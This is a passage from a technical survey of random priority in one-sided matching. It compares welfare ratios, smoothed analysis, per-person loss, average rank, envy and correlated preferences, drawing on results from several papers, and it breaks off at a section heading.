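The formula reduces to (n − k + 1)/n for the favorite, which is the share of items still available. Averaged over all positions in the order, this is just over ½. In large groups, half the people get their favorite, two thirds get one of their top two, and three quarters get one of their top three. The pure lottery gives each person their favorite with probability 1/n.

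This gives a bound that doesn't depend on μ. With unit-range values a favorite is always worth 1, so random priority's expected welfare is at least (n + 1)/2, even if people value nothing else. The optimum is at most n, so the ratio of expectations is below 2. The average-case ratio is also at most 2 in the limit as n grows, because the number of people who get their favorite varies little. For a given order of choosing, whether one person finds their favorite still available is independent of whether the others do. With 10,000 people, the number who do has a mean of about 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 41, and averaging over all possible orders can't increase that variation.

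When μ is 0.01, Gao and Zhang's theorem bounds the ratio by 100, while this argument bounds it by 2. But this argument requires a stronger assumption, that each person's favorite is equally likely to be any of the items, independently of everyone else's. Gao and Zhang's proof works wherever the 1s in the table are, even if everyone has the same favorite.

The argument also carries over to other scales, including unit-sum values, a case Deng and colleagues left open. It relies on a person's chance of getting their favorite not depending on how much it is worth to them. Random priority then achieves, in expectation, more than half the total value of everyone's favorites, and no assignment can be worth more than that total. This result covers only the ratio of expectations, because on a scale without a fixed top value, a few people with very large values could make the ratio vary a lot from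 table to table.

### Small means and unbounded values

The gap between random priority and the lottery is widest when people want few items. Suppose 100 people rank the items independently at random, and each values their favorite at 1 and everything else at about 0. On average, one person gets their favorite under the lottery, compared with 50.5 people under random priority. The best assignment averages only 63.4 because some people share a favorite. The ratio of expectations is about 1.26 for random priority and 63 for the lottery.

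In a related case, people like a few items equally and have no use for the rest. *Greedy Online Bipartite Matching on Random Graphs* (Mastin and Jaillet, 2013) studies this as a problem in online advertising, where requests arrive one at a time and each must get a suitable slot immediately or go without. In terms of people and items, each person likes each of the n items independently with probability c/n, and so likes c items on average. People arrive one at a time, and each takes a random item from those they like that are still free, or gets nothing if there are none.

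Mastin and Jaillet tracked the share of items taken as people arrive. In large groups, this share follows a simple differential equation, because the chance that the next person finds an item they like depends only on how many items are left. Solving it shows that a share 1 − ln(2 − e^(−c))/c of people are satisfied. For c = 1 that is about 51%, while the best assignment satisfies about 54%. The rule achieves at least 0.837 of the optimum at every density they considered, from people who like almost nothing to people who like almost everything. The mean value when c = 1 is 1/n, so for 10,000 people the 1/μ bound would be 10,000, far worse than the worst-case bound of 71.

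Random priority as usually defined does less well here, because a person who likes none of the remaining items still has to take one, and a later person may have wanted it. The chance of finding a liked item when m are left is 1 − (1 − c/n)^m. Averaging this over all positions gives a satisfied share of 1 − (1 − e^(−c))/c, or about 37% when c = 1. The ratio of expectations is then about 1.48, and it stays below 2 for every c. So an organiser whose participants may want only a few of the items could gain a good deal by letting people decline. The lottery satisfies about c people, however large the group is.

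The 1/μ bound relies on no item being worth more than 1, so it can fail when values have no upper limit. If values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, most are modest and a few are several times the mean. The lottery then gives everyone an expected value of 1, and its ratio grows roughly with the logarithm of n, although the formula would give a ratio of 1. Under random priority, someone choosing among m items expects 1 + ½ + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for the first of 100 people and 1 for the last. Random priority's ratio of expectations tends to 1, though slowly.

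| Values of 100 people, drawn independently | Pure lottery | Random priority | Best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 50 | 95.8 | about 98.4 |
| Favorite worth 1, everything else about 0 | 1 | 50.5 | 63.4 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 100 | 424 | at most 519 |

### Where independence stops helping

All of these better results depend on people disagreeing about which items they like. Someone who chooses late does well because the earlier picks are unrelated to their own tastes. Students choosing rooms are unlikely to have such unrelated tastes, since most prefer large rooms to small ones.

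Students can rank the rooms the same way even when their values are independent. Suppose each room has a known quality and each student's value for it is that quality plus a small independent error. If the errors are small compared with the differences in quality, all students submit the same ranking, and random priority gives each of them the same chances as the lottery. Gao and Zhang's theorem for values with different distributions covers this case as long as the average quality isn't close to 0. Random priority therefore keeps the guarantee it shares with the lottery. The argument from favorites gives no useful guarantee here, because only one student can get the room that everyone ranks first.

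Gao and Zhang left open the case of correlated preferences and the search for tighter bounds that use more of the structure of the assignment problem. The first step of their proof partly addresses correlated preferences, since a high average value limits the loss whether or not preferences are correlated. The unresolved inputs have similar rankings and a low average value, and a large loss on them also requires sharp differences in intensity like those in the common-ranking instance.

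## Adding small random noise to the worst inputs

Drawing every value independently ignores any structure that real preferences share. Smoothed analysis keeps the structure of a chosen input and adds a little noise to it. In Deng and colleagues' version for mechanisms, an adversary picks a table A, and each value then receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ measures the overall size of the entries. They proved that for large n, random priority's expected ratio on the noisy table is at most about 2e^(3/2)/σ, or 9/σ.

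Values stay between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to redrawing any value that the noise pushes outside that range. Each person's 0 and 1 stay fixed, so with 10,000 people the noise can change all but 20,000 of the 100 million values.

For a fixed σ, the bound of 9/σ stays the same as n grows, while the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to √n. As far as Deng and colleagues knew, no one had previously shown such a gap between the two measures for a mechanism.

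### Comparing noisy tables with uniformly random ones

Like the average-case theorems, the proof uses the fact that random priority's welfare is at least n times the average value in the table. If welfare is below n/t for some t, the average value must be below 1/t, and few tables have an average that low. When the free values are uniformly random, the probability of drawing such a table is at most about (2e/t)^N, where N = n(n − 2) is the number of free values. For 10,000 people and t = 90, this bound is 1/16.5 raised to the power of about 100 million.

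Noisy tables cluster around the table the adversary picked, so they aren't uniformly random. The rest of the proof bounds how much this clustering can raise the probability of a bad table. It has two cases, depending on the standard deviation of the noise, s = σ‖A‖.

In the first case, s is at most 1, so the probability density of a noisy value is at most e^(1/2)/s times its density under a uniform draw. For s = 0.1 this factor is 16.5. At worst it applies to every free value at once, so the noise can make bad tables up to 16.5^N times as likely, which just cancels their rarity at t = 90. Deng and colleagues then make t slightly larger, by a factor that shrinks to 1 as n grows, to bring the total probability of bad tables below 1/n. The ratio on a bad table is at most of order √n, so these tables add almost nothing to the expected ratio. On all other tables the ratio is at most t, because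 the optimum can't exceed n. The required t is about 2e^(3/2)/s, which is at most 2e^(3/2)/σ because ‖A‖ is at least 1.

In the second case, s is greater than 1. The interval from 0 to 1 then covers only a small, nearly flat part of the bell curve, so the noisy values are close to uniform. The factor is at most e^(1/2), or about 1.65, and the same steps give a bound of 2e^(3/2), or about 9.

Both cases assume that σ is larger than 1/√n. For smaller σ, Deng and colleagues use the worst-case bound, which is already below a constant times 1/σ, so the theorem does not improve on the worst-case bound at those noise levels.

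### How much noise counts as small

Suppose ‖A‖ is the largest entry, which is always 1. With σ = 0.1, a typical disturbance is a tenth of the scale, and the bound is about 90. With 10,000 people, the common-ranking instance has a ratio of 67 without noise, and no input has a ratio much above 71. The bound improves on the worst case only for groups of more than about 16,000 people at σ = 0.1, and more than about 1.6 million at σ = 0.01. New York's supplementary round had just over 8,000 students, too few for the bound to help at either noise level.

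Other choices of norm for ‖A‖ give smaller bounds for the same σ, but only by adding far more noise. Deng and colleagues don't choose one norm, but they show that ‖A‖ is at least 1 for the usual ones, including the largest entry and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every row of the table contains a 1, so the Euclidean norm is at least √n. Any σ above 1/√n then produces noise with a standard deviation above 1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

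Under the Euclidean norm, the first case of the proof therefore never arises. Either σ is at most 1/√n and the theorem only repeats the worst-case bound, or the noise is so large that the original input hardly matters. Even at a standard deviation of 1, a value that started at 0 averages 0.46 after the noise is added, and one that started just below 1 averages 0.54. With that much noise, the theorem is close to an average-case theorem for uniform values.

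Analyses of the simplex method use a third convention. As Bach and colleagues describe it, the input is scaled so that no row has a Euclidean norm above 1, and then noise of size σ is added to each entry. For an unscaled table, this is equivalent to multiplying σ by the largest row norm. In the common-ranking instance, person 100's row has the largest norm, about 10, because that person values 100 items at about 1 each.

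| Meaning of ‖A‖ | Size on the common-ranking instance, n = 10,000 | Standard deviation of the noise at σ = 0.1 | Average of a near-zero value after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Norm of the longest row | 10 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Euclidean norm of the whole table | 122 | 12 | 0.50 |

In the journal version, Deng and colleagues call the noise small. This is fair only if ‖A‖ means the largest entry of A, so the rest of this section uses that norm.

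### Where the extra welfare comes from

Deng and colleagues explain the theorem by pointing out that everyone ranks the items alike in the bad input, and that random noise would break up this agreement. Their proof uses only the high average value that the noise produces, not the loss of agreement.

In the common-ranking instance, almost all of the 100 million values are close to 0, so noise can raise them appreciably but can barely lower them. In Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' version, each person's near-zero values are small positive numbers below 1/n, except for the last item's value, which is exactly 0. The rule that protects exact 0s therefore applies to only one value per person. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the small positive values rise to an average of about 0.08. The pure lottery, which doesn't use anyone's preferences, then achieves a welfare of about 800, eight times the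 optimum before the noise.

| Welfare on the common-ranking instance, n = 10,000 | Before the noise | After noise with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lottery | 1.5 | about 800 |
| Random priority | 1.5 | about 3,800 |
| Best assignment | 100 | at most about 4,100 |

The intuition about rankings explains part of this table. Once the noise gives people different tastes, random priority lets them act on those tastes and achieves nearly five times as much welfare as the lottery. Random priority's ratio falls from 67 to no more than about 1.1. But almost all of the welfare in the right-hand column comes from the noise. The 100 people whose losses made the input bad account for at most 100 of the 4,100.

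The added value also gives a shorter proof with a better constant. After noise with a small standard deviation σ, any value averages at least about 0.8σ, with the minimum when it starts at 0. With 100 million independent values, the table's average is almost certain to be close to its expected value or above it. The optimum is at most n, so the ratio is at most about 1.25/σ, or 12.5 when σ is 0.1, compared with 90 from the published proof. This argument applies equally to the pure lottery, as did the argument for the average-case theorems. Gao and Zhang had to exclude tables in which most values are negligible, but noise of a fixed size turns every table into one that their theorem would cover.

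How the limits are handled makes little difference. Setting negative results to 0 instead of redrawing them would halve the average of a near-zero value to about 0.04, but the lottery would still achieve about 400.

This problem is less serious when the measure is running time. Noise in a linear program affects the number of steps only by changing the algorithm's path, whereas noise in a table of values also directly changes the total the analyst measures. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) notes that smoothed analysis can apply to any measure of performance, but has worked best for the running times of algorithms that are slow only on highly contrived inputs.

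### Noise that leaves zeros alone

Some values of zero would stay at zero in practice. A wheelchair user who cannot enter a room gets nothing from it, even if their tastes change slightly. If the noise has to preserve every such zero, the theorem fails. An adversary could make every value in the common-ranking instance exactly 0 or 1 and have a fixed rule break ties in the common order. Noise that preserves all the 0s and 1s leaves this table unchanged, so its ratio is still 67.

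The classic bad input for the simplex method can likewise remain slow to solve after adding noise that leaves its zeros unchanged. Bach and colleagues point out that it also remains slow when the noise is proportional to each entry, another remedy that Spielman and Teng suggested.

Proportional noise doesn't fix random priority's poor ratio either. Suppose each of the near-zero values in the common-ranking instance is ten times the next one down, and noise changes every value by about 10%. The noise is too small to reorder the near-zero items, and their values stay near zero. The people who want only item 1 still take items 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and the ratio remains above 60.

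### The case for calling the bad input fragile

Bad inputs are isolated for the version of the simplex method that Spielman and Teng analyzed. If tables with a high ratio are isolated too, a housing office is very unlikely to encounter one.

The common-ranking instance, taken literally, does look isolated. It requires 9,900 people who care about only one item to agree on the order of 9,999 others that are almost worthless to them. If their values for those items differ by less than a billionth, noise of one part in a million would scramble the order completely. Once item 1 is gone, these people would then spread out over the remaining items, much as indifferent people do in the case that Adamczyk and colleagues studied, and the ratio would drop from 67 to about 3 or less. The value added by the noise can't explain this drop, because it raises random priority's welfare by only about 0.04.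 It is hard to see why thousands of people would agree so exactly about things they don't care about, and this is the best reason to think the theorem captures something real.

But a smoothed ratio lets the adversary choose the table knowing the noise level, so the adversary can make the crowd's agreement survive the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. The adversary can let the crowd value items 2 to 100 at 0.01 each and the later items at about 0. Noise rarely raises the value of any of the later items above 0.005, so the crowd still prefers items 2 to 100 and takes them all within about the first 100 picks. Only about one of the 100 people who value those items at about 1 gets one.

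Random priority's welfare on this table is still about 40, and the ratio is only about 3.5. Nearly all of the 40 comes from the other 9,900 people, each of whom gets an item that the noise has made worth about 0.004 to them. This total hides the fact that random priority almost completely fails to serve the 100 people with the most to gain. If the noise and the 9,900 people's small values are both a tenth as large, the ratio is about 18. If they are a hundredth as large, it is about 43.

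Noise breaks up agreement when the shared preference is close to zero, but not when everyone shares a weak preference that is several times larger than the differences between people. For example, students who barely care about floor area may still all prefer a slightly larger room. For such tables, the smoothed ratio improves mainly because the noise adds welfare.

### Changed tastes, misjudgments and imprecise data

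Whether the added welfare should count depends on what the noise represents. Bach and colleagues find the same ambiguity in work on the simplex method, where researchers have interpreted the noise as the fragility of bad inputs, rounding in computer arithmetic, or measurement error. They find weaknesses in all three interpretations and attribute the ambiguity to assumptions chosen for mathematical simplicity rather than based on observation.

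For random priority, the noise could be in people's tastes, their judgment or a researcher's data about them. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two models of noise for the related problem of dividing items without envy. The values with noise added are people's true values in an earlier smoothed model by Bai and colleagues, whereas in the 2026 model the true values stay fixed and the algorithm receives only noisy versions of them.

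Deng and colleagues' formula fits the earlier model because it computes both the optimum and random priority's welfare from the noisy table, which treats the noise as a real change in taste. This could describe a housing office whose students resemble last year's but have some quirks of their own. A student who likes the view from an unpopular room is better off with it, so the extra welfare is real. The model also assumes that people's quirks are independent and large enough to matter, and this assumption needs defending. If nearly all values start near 0, independent quirks also make the group much easier to please than before.

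If the noise instead represents misjudgment, people choose according to the noisy values, but their welfare depends on the original ones. On the common-ranking instance, these errors raise true welfare from 1.5 to at least about 33, because people who misjudge near-worthless items spread out over them.

Errors can also greatly reduce welfare. Suppose 10,000 people share a favorite item, and nearly all of them also have an item of their own, worth 0.1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. Without errors, random priority gives almost everyone who misses the favorite their own item, for a total welfare of about 1,000. Now suppose people misjudge each value with a standard deviation of 0.1. Among thousands of near-worthless items, some look worth 0.4 by chance, so nearly everyone picks one of those over their own item. On average, fewer than 20 people end up with their own item, and true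 welfare drops below 3. The ratio is over 300. The worst-case bound of 71 doesn't apply, because it assumes that people pick the item they actually like best.

Under this reading, more noise can therefore make matters worse, while the smoothed bound of 9/σ always improves as σ grows. Dang and colleagues likewise find that errors weaken their guarantees when true values are fixed. For example, one of their bounds on envy contains a term proportional to √n times the number of items times the largest possible error. Bach and colleagues object on similar grounds to smoothed analysis of the simplex method, because it gives stronger guarantees for noisier data, whereas the makers of linear programming software advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

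If the noise is only in a researcher's data, it distorts the estimate of the ratio but doesn't affect the mechanism, because participants still know what they want and random priority never uses the researcher's data. A researcher who surveyed the 10,000 people in the common-ranking instance, with errors like those in the theorem and a standard deviation of 0.1, would calculate a ratio of about 1.1 when the true one was 67. Deng and colleagues motivate smoothed analysis by saying that the data in practical inputs are slightly noisy and imprecise, which suggests that the noise is only in the data, but their formula doesn't model that case.

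## How ratio, loss per person and average rank give different verdicts

The guarantees so far use the ratio of optimal to achieved welfare, which can be large simply because there was little to gain. In the common-ranking instance with 10,000 people, the ratio is 67, but the loss per person (optimal minus achieved welfare, divided by the number of people) is only about 0.01.

If the group of 100 people who value more than the top item grows while the pattern stays the same, the two measures move in opposite directions.

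| Size of the group, n = 10,000 | Best assignment | Random priority | Ratio | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,251 | 4.0 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, each person i from 1 to 10,000 values items 1 to i at about 1. The ratio is only 2, yet the average person loses about 50 times as much as in the top row. The loss per person equals the optimal welfare per person multiplied by 1 − 1/ratio, so it can be large only if the best assignment gives many people items they value highly.

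For a given group of people, the ratio and the loss per person always rank two mechanisms in the same order, because both mechanisms are compared with the same optimum. The two measures can disagree only when comparing results across groups. A worst-case guarantee depends on such a comparison, because it requires identifying the worst input.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Suppose having any room is worth 1 to every student, on top of the values above. In the top row the optimum becomes 10,100 and random priority achieves 10,001.5, so the ratio falls from 67 to 1.01. The loss per person is still 0.01. People's choices among lotteries don't show which zero point is right, because adding a constant to all of someone's utilities leaves those choices unchanged.

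Loss per person has a different weakness, because it doesn't show who loses. In the top row, the group of 100 has an expected total of about 0.5 under random priority instead of 100, while the other 9,900 people gain about 0.0001 each.

### A measure derived from six axioms

Loss per person still requires a way to put different people's utilities on one scale. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, asked which measure would follow if the only information were each person's preferences over lotteries. They call an outcome efficient if no alternative, including a lottery, is better for someone and worse for nobody. Their measure has to satisfy six axioms:

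- If everyone likes one outcome at least as much as another and someone likes it more, its inefficiency is lower. If everyone is indifferent between the two, their inefficiency is equal.
- Swapping people's names makes no difference.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the expected inefficiency of its outcomes.
- Removing some options doesn't change the difference in inefficiency between any two that remain, as long as each person's best option and worst efficient option stay equally good.
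- If several identical groups all receive the same outcome, the difference in inefficiency between two outcomes is the same as for one group.
- Some outcome has an inefficiency of zero.

Only one measure satisfies all six, apart from the choice of unit. The lottery axiom makes inefficiency a linear function of people's utilities, and the first axiom ensures that raising anyone's utility lowers it. The axiom about removing options then ties each person's weight to the distance between their best and worst efficient outcomes. Swapping names makes the weights equal, copying groups turns the sum into an average, and the last axiom fixes the zero. The result is

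inefficiency of x = max over y of V(y) − V(x), where V(x) = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are its lowest and highest values over efficient outcomes. This measure is loss per person on a different scale. It gives 0 to the worst item a person could receive in an efficient assignment, whereas unit-range values give 0 to the person's least liked item.

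Changing the scale can change the measured loss. Suppose Ana values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, Ben values them at 1, 0.2 and 0, and Cleo likes c best. Every efficient assignment gives c to Cleo. Random priority does too, and in effect tosses a coin between Ana and Ben for a. With unit-range values, total value is highest when Ana gets b and Ben gets a, so the coin toss lowers expected total value by 0.35. On the new scale, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, because neither can get c in an efficient assignment, so the coin toss causes no loss.

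Kenneth Arrow made a similar objection in 1951. As Gonczarowski and Segev recount, he called summing utilities scaled from 0 to 1 "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding or removing options that nobody should choose can change the result. The new measure avoids this problem but discards information. If c is a room that Ana and Ben would find equally unbearable, comparing b with c does help show which of them would mind b more.

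An organiser who knew people's values could compute the measure. The hard part is finding each person's worst efficient item. To find Ana's, the organiser can work up from the bottom of her list, checking for each item whether everyone else could get something they prefer to it. The first item that passes is her worst efficient item, and a standard matching algorithm can do each check quickly. This method works only for the worst item. Deciding whether an efficient assignment could give Ana some other particular item is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

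### The worst loss is about one half

Gonczarowski and Segev proved that every ordinal mechanism has a worst loss per person of at least 1/2 − 1/n. Their proof uses essentially the input in the last row of the table above. Because all the rankings are identical, an anonymous ordinal mechanism is again equivalent to the pure lottery, which achieves half the optimum on this input. The 1/n comes from the person who values everything at about 1. On the new scale, this person's tiny differences in value stretch to fill the range from 0 to 1, and the best assignment for the others leaves this person with their last choice.

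The analysis of random priority reuses Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' count of how many "good" people remain after each pick, but takes the difference between optimal and achieved welfare instead of their ratio. This gives a worst loss of at most ln 2, or about 0.693. Every ordinal mechanism has a worst loss of at least ½, which is about 72% of 0.693, so none can have a worst loss more than about 28% below random priority's.

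Gonczarowski and Segev left tighter bounds as an open problem. For large groups, a 2011 theorem closes nearly all of the gap. In *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, Bhalgat and colleagues took an arbitrary assignment as a benchmark and counted the people who do at least as well under random priority. After t picks, t of the n items are gone. If which items were gone were independent of who was still waiting, the next person's benchmark item would be gone with probability t/n. That person would then do at least as well as in the benchmark with probability at least 1 − t/n, which averages about ½ over all positions.

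Which items are gone depends on who is still waiting. But if an item is taken while the person who gets it in the benchmark is still waiting, it would also have been taken had that person picked earlier, because an extra early pick never leaves the others with more to choose from. This limits the effect of the dependence, and the paper's inequalities imply that, on average, at least n/2 − 1 people match the benchmark.

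Now let the benchmark be the best assignment. People who match it lose nothing, and the others lose at most 1 each, so the loss per person is at most 1/2 + 1/n. This also holds on Gonczarowski and Segev's scale, because random priority produces only efficient assignments, which keep everyone's utility between 0 and 1. With 10,000 people, random priority has a worst loss of at most 0.5001, and every ordinal mechanism has a worst loss of at least 0.4999, so the possible improvement is at most 0.04%, not 28%.

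The pure lottery's worst loss is much higher, at 0.9999 per person when everyone wants a different item and nothing else.

### Average rank

Organisers often know how people rank the items but not how much they value them. Nikzad (2022), in *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets*, notes that school districts report how many students got their first choice, second choice and so on, and that Teach For America, which places graduates in schools, uses such counts to choose its assignments. A common summary is the average rank, the average position of people's assigned items on their own lists.

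Suppose everyone's ranking is random and independent of the others. When m items remain, the best of them has an expected rank of (n + 1)/(m + 1) on the next person's list, as in uniform hashing, because the m items divide the list into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. Averaging this over m from 1 to n gives random priority an average rank of

((n + 1)/n) × (H(n + 1) − 1)

where H(n + 1) is again 1 + ½ + … + 1/(n + 1). This is about 4.2 for 100 people and 8.8 for 10,000, and it keeps growing, roughly as ln n.

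Nikzad proved that the best possible average rank stays below a constant, which is about 7.75 for large n. In his simulations it was about 1.83 for both 1,000 and 10,000 people. Random priority's average rank for 10,000 people is therefore almost five times the best possible.

In large groups, no assignment can give everyone one of their k favorites for some fixed k, which rules out a simpler proof of this. With 10,000 people, about 500 items are in nobody's top three, and someone has to take them. Nikzad's proof therefore links each person to their three favorites and also links each item to the people, usually at least three, who rank it highest among those who don't have it in their top three. These links almost always contain a complete assignment, and an item's worst link has an expected rank of at most about 7.75. A good assignment gives the 500 unpopular items to people who rank them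 fourth or fifth, say. Under random priority, many of these items go to the last people to choose, who may rank them anywhere.

The distribution of ranks shows the same thing. In *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem*, Aldous (2000) proved that when values are independent and uniform, the share of people who get their k-th choice in the assignment with the highest total value tends to 1/2ᵏ, a distribution with a mean of 2. Under random priority, the share tends to 1/(k(k + 1)).

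| Share of people in a large group | Random priority | Assignment with the highest total value |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 50% | 50% |
| Second choice | 16.7% | 25% |
| Third choice | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Fourth to tenth choice | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| Worse than tenth | 9.1% | 0.1% |

An office that published only the number of first choices would see no difference. Random priority's average rank is high mainly because of the people who choose late. With 10,000 people, the last 1% to choose account for 48% of the sum of all ranks. The last person gets whatever is left, which has an expected rank of about 5,000. By contrast, *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) studies a rule that makes the worst-off person's rank as good as possible, and proves that this rank averages at most ln n plus a constant, where ln n is about 9 for 10,000 people.

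A small surplus of items removes most of the problem. With 11,000 rooms for 10,000 students, the last student still chooses from 1,001 rooms, and the average rank under random priority falls from 8.8 to about 2.6. It stays near 2.6 for larger groups with the same ratio of rooms to students.

The same random preferences gave nearly optimal welfare when values were uniform, because one place on a list of 10,000 is worth only about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of seven places therefore lowers welfare by about 0.0007 per person. Average rank is equivalent to welfare on a scale where value falls in equal steps. On that scale, random priority achieves 99.92% of the maximum and the best assignment achieves 99.99%, even though the average rank under random priority is almost five times that under the best assignment.

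| Input, n = 10,000 | Welfare ratio | Loss per person | Average rank, random priority | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-ranking instance | 67 | 0.01 | 5,000.5 | 5,000.5 |
| Person i values items 1 to i, up to n | 2.0 | 0.50 | 5,000.5 | 5,000.5 |
| Independent uniform values | 1.0007 | 0.0007 | 8.8 | about 1.8 |

Average rank doesn't show any loss in the first two rows. When everyone has the same ranking, every assignment gives one person their first choice, another their second, and so on, so the average is always the same.

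Random priority can also do badly on average rank. Bhalgat and colleagues constructed an input where some assignment gives everyone an item near the top of their list, but random priority's average rank is about n/3. People and items come in numbered blocks, and each person ranks a few items from every earlier block above the item meant for them. People from later blocks use up the early items, and the people who needed those items get ones far down their own lists. Whenever such a good assignment exists, n/3 is roughly the worst random priority can do.

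### Can an organiser minimize average rank?

Nikzad proved that with four or more items, no rule that always picks an assignment with the lowest average rank is truthful. A person may gain by moving an unpopular item down their list, because giving them that item then raises the average rank more.

Ranking items truthfully is still optimal under some beliefs. Suppose the organiser picks at random among all assignments with the lowest average rank, and a participant believes that the other rankings are random and independent, so they have no idea which items will be popular. Their chance of getting the item they list k-th depends only on k and never rises with k, so they do best by listing the items in their true order. This result doesn't cover students who know which dormitory everyone wants, and Nikzad left the case of correlated preferences open.

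*(Non-)Obvious Manipulability of Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms* (2022) proves a weaker property that doesn't depend on beliefs. If every assignment with the lowest average rank has a positive chance of being chosen, the mechanism is not obviously manipulable. Roughly, this means no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty. Someone who can predict what others will report may still gain by lying.

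No one yet knows whether a truthful mechanism can keep the average rank constant as groups grow. Such a mechanism would have to be inefficient or let people change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves, because Sophie Bade showed that any other truthful mechanism is equivalent to random priority.

### Envy

Envy is easier to measure than welfare because it requires only one person's values. Connor and colleagues proved a limit of √2 for random priority, which cannot be tightened because earlier examples come arbitrarily close to it.

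The theorem covers people who each receive one item and always choose honestly. Each person can assign any non-negative values to the items, as long as at least one value is above zero. The numbers of people and items may differ. The expectation is over the random order, so the result concerns people's prospects before the draw and doesn't limit how much the last person envies the first afterwards.

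Random priority can produce envy before the order is drawn, even though everyone has the same chance of every position. Suppose Ana values a at 1, b at almost 1 and c at 0. Ben likes b best, then a, then c, while Cleo likes a best, then c, then b. Over the six possible orders, Ana gets a three times, b once and c twice, for an expected value of about 4/6. Ben gets b five times, which Ana would value at about 5/6, so her envy ratio is about 5/4. She couldn't get Ben's chances by submitting his ranking, because she would then compete with him for b.

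A short argument shows that the ratio can't exceed 2. Each order can be paired with the one in which Ana and Ben swap places. In the order where Ana chooses before Ben, everything Ben gets in either order is still available to her, so her item is worth at least as much to her as either of his. Summed over all the pairs, Ben's items are therefore worth at most twice as much to her as her own. Lowering the bound from 2 to √2 takes a much longer proof.

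Connor and colleagues also studied people who choose items over several rounds, as in a sports draft. If the values of a person's items add up, drawing a new order for each round keeps the bound at √2. Keeping the same order throughout raises it to between 1.5 and 1.71. These results assume that people choose honestly, although they can sometimes gain by choosing strategically when there are several rounds.

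Low envy is weak evidence of high welfare. The pure lottery has a better envy ratio than random priority (exactly 1), but it gives nobody a higher expected utility.

### Which measure fits which use

The ratio works best where zero has a clear meaning and all amounts are in the same unit, as in an auction, where amounts are in money and a bidder who wins nothing and pays nothing gains nothing. Dormitory rooms have no such natural zero, so loss per person is the better choice there. Multiplying it by the number of students gives the most that a perfect assignment could add. An office needs that total to decide whether a more complicated system is worth its cost. It also needs to know who would benefit, which an average doesn't show. Gonczarowski and Segev deliberately ignore how the loss is distributed, because they want to measure only the overall loss.

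Average rank is useful when an office has only rankings, but it can mislead when many items are alike. A student ranking 30 identical rooms may get their 25th choice and be no worse off than if they had gotten their first.

A more basic objection applies to every measure that adds up utilities. Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning." The objection also applies to average rank, which treats one place on Ana's list as equal to one place on Ben's. Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms make the comparison explicit, but the distance between each person's best and worst efficient outcomes still counts equally. Gonczarowski and Segev don't claim that these are the only reasonable axioms. If the axiom about removing options referred to each person's worst outcome instead of their worst efficient outcome, the same reasoning would lead back to unit-range values.

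Bhalgat and colleagues avoided the comparison by counting the people who do at least as well as they would under a benchmark. This count treats trivial and important differences equally. In the common-ranking instance, about half of the 10,000 people match the best assignment, but almost all of them hardly value either the item they receive or the one they would get in the best assignment. On average, only about 0.5 of the 100 people with the most to gain match the best assignment.

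The worst loss of about one half is still much less arbitrary than the figure of 67, because its upper bound of 1/2 + 1/n depends only on how many people match the benchmark. The bound holds whenever each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, however unevenly they are spaced, so even someone who rejects unit-range values can accept it. However, it allows a loss of half the distance between the best and worst possible values.

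## Correlated preferences in large markets

The average-case theorems assume that people's preferences are independent, which is unrealistic for schools or flats. Most parents want good teachers and most tenants want a quiet street, so their rankings tend to be similar. Random priority's worst losses occur when everyone ranks the items in the same order.

Economists have studied shared tastes mainly by letting the number of participants in a market grow without limit and working out what a mechanism's outcome approaches. Their results look contradictory at first, partly because in some models the variety of items grows with the number of participants, while in others there are only more copies of the same few items.

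### A shared part and an individual part

Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets*, gave person i's utility from item o the form

Uᵢ(o) = U(uₒ, ξᵢₒ)

where uₒ is a common value, the same for everyone, and ξᵢₒ is an individual part, drawn separately for each person and item and uniform between 0 and 1. The function U is the same for everyone and increases in both parts. The common values can be any numbers between 0 and 1, as long as their distribution settles down as the market grows, so the items may fall into a few clear tiers or vary smoothly in quality.

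In the simplest case, U is the sum of the two parts. Suppose 10,000 flats have common values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Any two people's values for the flats then have a correlation of about ½. Every flat goes to someone, so the common values add up to about 5,000 in every assignment. Only the individual parts depend on who gets what, and they add at most 10,000, so no assignment is worth more than about 15,000, or 1.5 per person. The pure lottery is worth about 1 per person, because its individual parts average ½.

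Che and Tercieux proved that welfare per person approaches the upper bound as the market grows under every Pareto-efficient mechanism, meaning one whose outcome can't be changed to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Random priority is Pareto-efficient. The first person to choose gets their favorite item, so any improvement must leave that item with them. The second person then gets the best of what remains, and so on down the order. In simulations of the additive model with 2,000 people, the individual parts reached more than 98% of their maximum, even in the worst of 100 random orders.

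Unlike the 1/μ bound, this theorem distinguishes random priority from the pure lottery. However, letting people choose in alphabetical order is also Pareto-efficient and produces the same total in the limit, so the theorem does not favor random priority over it.

### Why nearly everyone finds a good match

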